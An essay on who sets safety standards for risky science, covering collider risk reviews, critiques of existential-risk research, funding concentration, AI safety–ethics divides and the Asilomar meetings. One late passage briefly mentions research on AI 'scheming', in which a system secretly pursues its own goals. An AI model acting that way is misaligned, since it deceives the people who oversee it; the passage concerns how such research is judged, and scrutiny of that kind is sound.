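A second group, at the European laboratory CERN, put the upper limit on the probability of catastrophe at two in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life. They added that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. At their limit, the expected number of catastrophes over those 50 million ten-year runs would be 50,000,000 × 0.00000002 = 1, a 63% chance of at least one. Even over ten years, the limit corresponds to an expected 120 deaths in a world of 6 billion people. The group's leader called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the population. Kent replied that nobody would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

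Brookhaven's reviewers then removed the reassuring phrases and wrote that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent thought this dealt with the scientific complaint but not the public one. As he understood it, the US government had approved the experiment partly based on the first version, and he knew of no attempt to get new approval. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still sent readers to the first version.

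He thought the collider's true risk was probably zero, but objected that nobody had agreed on an acceptable level of risk before asking whether this one was acceptable. The standards he discusses differ enormously.

| Standard | Highest acceptable risk of global catastrophe | Average deaths this allows among 6 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| The physicist Arthur Compton's reported limit for the first atomic bomb tests | 3 in a million | 18,000 |
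| The "asteroid test", under which a new risk may be as large as that of extinction by asteroid | About 1 in a billion per year | 6 per year |
| British rules on radioactive waste, scaled up to the whole world | 1 in 10¹⁵ per year | 0.000006 per year |
| The same rules, counting future generations | 1 in 10²² per year | Practically none |

The third figure comes from a comparison with British rules, which, as Kent reads them, don't allow a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. The world's population was over a billion times larger, so the acceptable risk of killing everyone should be at least a billion times smaller. Safety reports contain serious mistakes too often for any report to show directly that a risk is that low. A regulator who applied the limit literally might have to stop any experiment that somebody could tell a frightening story about. The comparison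 is more useful as evidence that the physicists were using a much looser standard than other industries have to meet.

Some officials liked the asteroid test because it seemed to require no more safety than nature provides. Kent answers that an industry couldn't excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that many more die naturally.

He wanted scientists to agree on limits well before an experiment and to involve experts with no stake in it. Such experts were hard to find for CERN's next machine, the Large Hadron Collider, because half of the world's particle physicists, according to CERN, come there for their research. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson reports that CERN drew all five members of its safety group from its own Theory Division.

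The safety argument also kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the new machine could make them under certain assumptions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black holes would quickly evaporate, but a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned it in 2004. CERN then commissioned a new argument based partly on the survival of certain dense stars. A physicist who had worked on the safety reports later called their conclusion "foregone".

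Honest researchers should change an argument when someone finds a problem with it, so the history alone doesn't show bias. The remark about a foregone conclusion is more damaging. If reviewers would declare a machine safe whatever they found, outsiders can learn nothing from their verdict and must rely on the published calculations. Even capable reviewers with good reason to be careful can miss simple things. One of the collider's magnets blew up in a test in 2007 because four engineering reviews had overlooked a basic balance of forces.

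Johnson wants courts to be able to judge such disputes. A judge can't check a calculation about dense stars, but can ask who chose the reviewers and what they stood to lose. Outsiders who know some mathematics can also check some of the figures. Kent only had to multiply two published numbers to notice that a risk limit allowed 120 deaths.

### A complaint about the whole field

Cremer and Kemp (2024), who had both worked in existential-risk research, argue in *Democratising Risk* that the field has a similar problem with who sets the standards. They say a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field and rests on three beliefs. The first is transhumanism, the view that people should explore ways of living beyond present human nature. The second is total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome has the largest total of well-being, so adding happy people improves the world. The third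 is strong longtermism, the view that in at least some situations the best choice is the one with the best expected effect on the far future.

These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's 2013 typology, failing to reach "technological maturity" is an existential catastrophe, so a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. They grant that an unpopular view can be true, but they object to letting a small group with unusual values decide which risks everyone else should run.

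They therefore want to separate how likely a disaster is from how bad it would be. This seems right, and it would prevent some common confusions. For example, journalists often report Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of human extinction, although it also covers a permanent collapse or dystopia. But the separation also weakens their criticism. A forecaster can estimate the chance that everyone will be dead by 2100 without any view about future populations, so rejecting total utilitarianism isn't by itself a reason to lower that estimate.

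They object to researchers' method of listing hazards and asking whether each one could kill everybody. Specialists in climate and natural disasters also study who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable they are, and how people respond. For example, governments might one day cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A researcher who studied this and a limited nuclear war separately might find each tolerable, but would miss the danger of the two together. If the war stopped the spraying for years, the suppressed warming would return quickly, while survivors were least able to cope.

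Cremer and Kemp accept that such an assessment is harder. It also conflicts somewhat with their wish for less speculation, because a model of how war, climate change and food shortages would combine needs many more assumptions than a model of one hazard.

They also accuse the field of treating new technology as unstoppable. Their counterexample is the 1976 treaty against hostile uses of weather modification, which seems to have discouraged further research. The accusation is less convincing now that so many AI company employees have called for ways to slow AI down.

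### When the remedy is the danger

Cremer and Kemp's most useful idea is response risk, the harm people may do in trying to prevent a catastrophe. A government that believes extinction is near can justify almost any emergency power. They point to nuclear weapons, which led the United States to give one person launch authority and to build a vast system of official secrecy.

In the simple rule for precautions, a precaution of cost C averts a fraction f of a loss L that has probability p. Suppose that it also has a probability r of causing an equally bad loss. It is then worthwhile only when

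p × f > r + C/L.

As the stakes grow, C/L shrinks towards zero, but r does not. Suppose a surveillance system would halve a 2% risk of extinction but carries a 1.5% risk of permanent tyranny, and that both outcomes are equally bad. The system would raise the total risk from 2% to 2.5%. The trillions of future lives at stake don't justify it, because extinction and tyranny both threaten them.

Cremer and Kemp are referring to a real proposal by Bostrom. He described a world in which new technology might let almost anyone destroy civilisation, and suggested that everyone might have to wear a device with cameras and microphones so that the authorities could intervene in time. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, notes that Bostrom conceded this might not be desirable all things considered. But Bostrom's published article included a box of policy implications, and officials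 who want more surveillance may not read the qualifications.

The evidence on how often emergency measures backfire is thin. One study that Cremer and Kemp cite found that governments which used more emergency powers after natural disasters had more deaths, even after adjusting for the size of the disaster. The powers may have done harm, or governments may have used them more when a rescue was already going badly. Response risk also applies to the bans that Cremer and Kemp want the field to consider, since a ban could drive dangerous work into secret programmes or block a technology that would have saved lives. They are right that researchers should estimate r, but it is often as speculative as p.

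### How colleagues responded

The two authors released a first version of their paper in December 2021, after 28 drafts and comments from more than 20 reviewers. They had chosen about half of the reviewers because they expected them to disagree. The authors say they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Some senior researchers tried to stop them from publishing, largely for fear that funders would take offence and stop supporting the authors or their institutions. Other people thanked them privately but didn't want their names connected with the argument. The authors thought the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism.

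They also said that many effective altruists had read the paper fairly and improved it, and that they didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified. After the paper appeared, a leading longtermist replied publicly that he was sorry they had gone through this. He offered to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, or to help find someone who would.

This is one side's account, and some reviewers may have thought the paper was weak. People who know the movement's ideas well and have heard the objections before might be both more likely to identify with the movement and harsher in their reviews. But the fear of losing funding can do harm even if no funder would punish a critic. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of losing their income may well decide that one critical paper isn't worth the risk, and nobody will know what they would have written.

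### Prizes, several funders and citizens

Prizes, such as Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest, are the easiest response to this problem. A funder can use a prize to show critics that it wants to hear from them, but the prize offers them little protection. If a contest like that one, with 135 entries, paid out $100,000, the average reward would be about $740, which is tiny compared with the value of a career. The funder also chooses the question and the judges. A better test of a prize than the number of entries would be whether the funder published replies to the strongest ones and then changed any grants.

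Having more funders would give critics more security. Suppose a critical project has a 30% chance of persuading any one funder. With five independent funders, the chance that at least one says yes is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%.

The same arithmetic underlies the unilateralist's curse, but here it helps dissenters find funding. It also makes bad projects more likely to be funded. If all five funders rely on the same advisers, the chance of funding stays close to 30%.

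The field is far from having five independent funders. Cremer and Kemp counted $196 million in grants for AI risks, not all of them existential, from Open Philanthropy by December 2021. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, reports that the organization has given more than $205 million to work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. It would be unfair to blame a donor for giving when few others would, but a researcher who offends this one has few other sources of funding.

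Cremer and Kemp would go further and send policy recommendations to citizens' assemblies, where ordinary people hear evidence, discuss it and vote. They cite theoretical work suggesting that a varied group can solve problems better than a group of more able people who think alike.

A simple model shows when that could be true. Measure errors in factors of ten. If each member of a group has an independent error of typical size s, and all of them share a bias b, the average of n estimates has a typical error of

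√(b² + s²/n).

Suppose 100 experts have small individual errors (s = 0.5) but share a bias of 1. Their average will be wrong by about a factor of 10. If 100 citizens have much larger individual errors (s = 2) but no shared bias, their average will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.6. But if the citizens share a bias of 1.5, perhaps because they all heard the same one-sided briefing, their average will be wrong by a factor of about 30. Which group is more accurate depends mainly on which has the smaller shared bias, and nobody has measured those biases for estimates of extinction risk.

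Citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended major changes in policy, so citizens don't always shrink from demanding measures once they have studied a threat. But those assemblies could draw on a mature science, which an assembly on AI or engineered pandemics would not have. Elected governments also neglected pandemics for years and voters did little to punish them, which casts doubt on Cremer and Kemp's expectation that voters will refuse to tolerate catastrophic risks. Assemblies seem best suited to deciding which risks are worth taking and what freedoms people would give up to reduce them, because citizens have as good a claim as any expert to decide those questions.

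### How separate are AI safety and AI ethics?

Researchers who study existential risk from AI could find disagreement in a neighboring field without convening a public assembly. Many AI ethics researchers think that talk of extinction distracts from the harms of existing systems, such as biased decisions. They know the technology and have no reason to protect the case for existential risk, so they could be valuable critics.

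In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists followed by a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They labelled authors by the keywords in their papers and linked any two who had written a paper together. To keep the network manageable, they included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

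Of the co-authorship links, 83.1% joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. The figure would have been about 50% if authors had chosen partners without regard to field. Chains of five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

The divide is probably real, but less stark than the main figure suggests. Of the 4,564 authors, 51% had used both vocabularies. Among safety authors, 73.5% of links stayed on their own side, compared with 68.2% among ethics authors. Those percentages imply exactly 83.1% overall if every author belongs to one side or the other, so Roytburg and Miller apparently either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to a side. They also give no comparison with other neighbouring fields, and two branches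 of chemistry might look just as separate.

The claim that a few people hold the fields together is weaker. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two sides, and randomly shuffling the labels lowered that share only to 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from some people writing papers with many others, and has little to do with safety or ethics.

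The study also covers only conference papers. Much of the argument about extinction takes place on forums and in reports, where the separation could be greater. A hostile review may also correct someone better than coauthoring a paper with them would.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, propose that the fields state their disagreements openly and work together on problems they already share, an approach they call "critical bridging". They consider this more promising than three other approaches, in which each side tries to discredit the other, refuses to engage, or attends the same conferences while talking past the other.

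Researchers compared 1,770 AI ethics papers with 1,780 AI safety papers to find where the fields overlap. Both fields worry about systems nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Their methods differ more. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers have better tools for examining what happens inside a model. A joint team could use those tools to find out why a hiring system rejects certain applicants, and ask the applicants what a useful explanation would contain.

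One of the two authors labelled all the papers, using only titles and abstracts, so the map is fairly rough. They also acknowledge that their proposal sets aside deeper disputes about values and the distant future, because it focuses on problems on which the fields can agree. Cooperation on benchmarks might build enough trust for those disputes to go better later, but it won't by itself subject the claim that AI could kill everyone to the criticism it needs.

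### The case for staying apart

Isolation also had advantages. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that for years most academics considered work on aligning powerful AI "very fringe". If early researchers had needed approval from ordinary journals and departments, many might have worked on something else, and the field would have had fewer trained people when AI companies began to take the problem seriously.

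Currie's account of creative science helps explain why. He distinguishes "cold" searches, in which researchers methodically try ideas close to what they already believe, from "hot" ones, in which they jump to distant ideas. For over a century, palaeontologists divided dinosaurs into two groups by the shape of their hips. In 2017 a new analysis proposed a different division. Critics produced an analysis that supported the old one, but could not show that it fitted the data clearly better. Once researchers no longer took the old division for granted, they could test ideas they had hardly considered before.

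He thinks science rewards cold searches, which suit familiar problems but not unprecedented ones. A group can explore widely without bold members if its members start from different assumptions or can't see one another's results. Suppose ten laboratories can use a familiar method that works 50% of the time or try a new one that, unknown to them, works 60% of the time. A laboratory gives up on the new method if its first three attempts fail, which has a 6.4% chance of happening (0.4³). If the other nine laboratories copy the first one's decision, there is the same 6.4% chance that all ten abandon the better method. If all ten test it separately, the chance that they all give up falls to about one in a trillion, but the testing takes 30 attempts instead of three.

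By this reasoning, a separate AI safety community was good for science as a whole. But the same reasoning applies inside that community, where people share offices, funders and friends, and may all follow the same early results. Transformer cites critics who say researchers rushed into one technique, the study of a model's internal workings, because grantmakers and one company's leaders favored it. Academics who study language complain that newcomers to this work reinvent existing methods. When Krueger asked safety researchers why they didn't publish in the usual places, one answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

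Returning to academic journals would solve only part of this problem. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to review a paper, and some overworked reviewers have a chatbot do it. Outsiders have also intervened without going through journals or conferences. One team compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with work in the 1970s on teaching language to apes, where enthusiastic researchers read too much into what the animals did. The team wanted stricter evidence because it took the danger seriously. Such criticism is most useful after a group has had time to develop an unusual idea but before anyone asks governments to act on it.

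### Who was in the room at Asilomar

Scientists who want to show that experts can govern themselves often cite a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Biologists had just learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Nobody had been hurt, but some researchers feared that the work might create a dangerous organism. In an open letter, the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they could discuss the risks, and as far as anyone can tell, the scientists did so.

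According to Sundaram, about 150 molecular biologists, a handful of lawyers, one bioethicist, and a few journalists who had agreed to delay their reports then met to decide what should happen next. After three days they recommended matching physical containment to the estimated risk of each experiment, using safer organisms, and continuing to postpone the most dangerous work. Their recommendations became the basis of regulation in the United States and influenced rules in much of the world.

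The agenda left out biological weapons and gene therapy. The historian Charles Weiner complained that the scientists had defined the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means", which excluded the question of what the research was for. The scientists may also have hoped that visible caution would head off stricter laws. Their narrow focus probably helped them agree, though, since 150 people with similar training can settle containment levels in three days more easily than the ethics of altering human genes.

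About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The organisers invited social scientists, ethicists and security specialists as well as biologists, and this time the agenda included biological weapons, along with AI and synthetic cells. By inviting a wider group, they addressed much of the criticism of the 1975 conference, but the new meeting produced nothing as definite as the containment rules of 1975. The biologists who warned about mirror life combined a narrow technical review with a broader debate about limits.

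The organisers still chose the guests at both meetings. Sceptics who thought the concern was exaggerated, or that the research should stop, had no right to attend. An organiser could easily address this by reserving some places for people the critics nominate.

### Assessments that come round again

A standing assessment brings experts back to the same question every few years, whereas the members of a single meeting may never have to revisit what they decided. The UN's climate panel is the best-known example of a standing assessment. For AI, governments have backed the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in January 2025.

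Roytburg and Miller complain that landmark reports of this kind concentrate on technical control and existential risk and largely neglect bias and fairness. That seems harsh, because the 2025 edition has a section on bias, but their underlying concern is reasonable. An assessment summarises published research, so if people who were already worried about a threat wrote most of that research, even a fair summary will favour their view. Governments can appoint a wider range of authors, but those authors can't summarise criticism that nobody has had the money or courage to write.

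Regular editions make it much easier to correct earlier claims. Brookhaven's reviewers could revise their paper without anyone reconsidering the decision that rested on it. Each edition of a recurring report could include a list of the previous edition's main claims, which of them had failed, and why. It could also include the range of members' estimates and a signed section by those who dissent. A minister who read only that 100 experts agreed on a cautious sentence would not know whether ten of them thought the danger was negligible and ten thought it was urgent.
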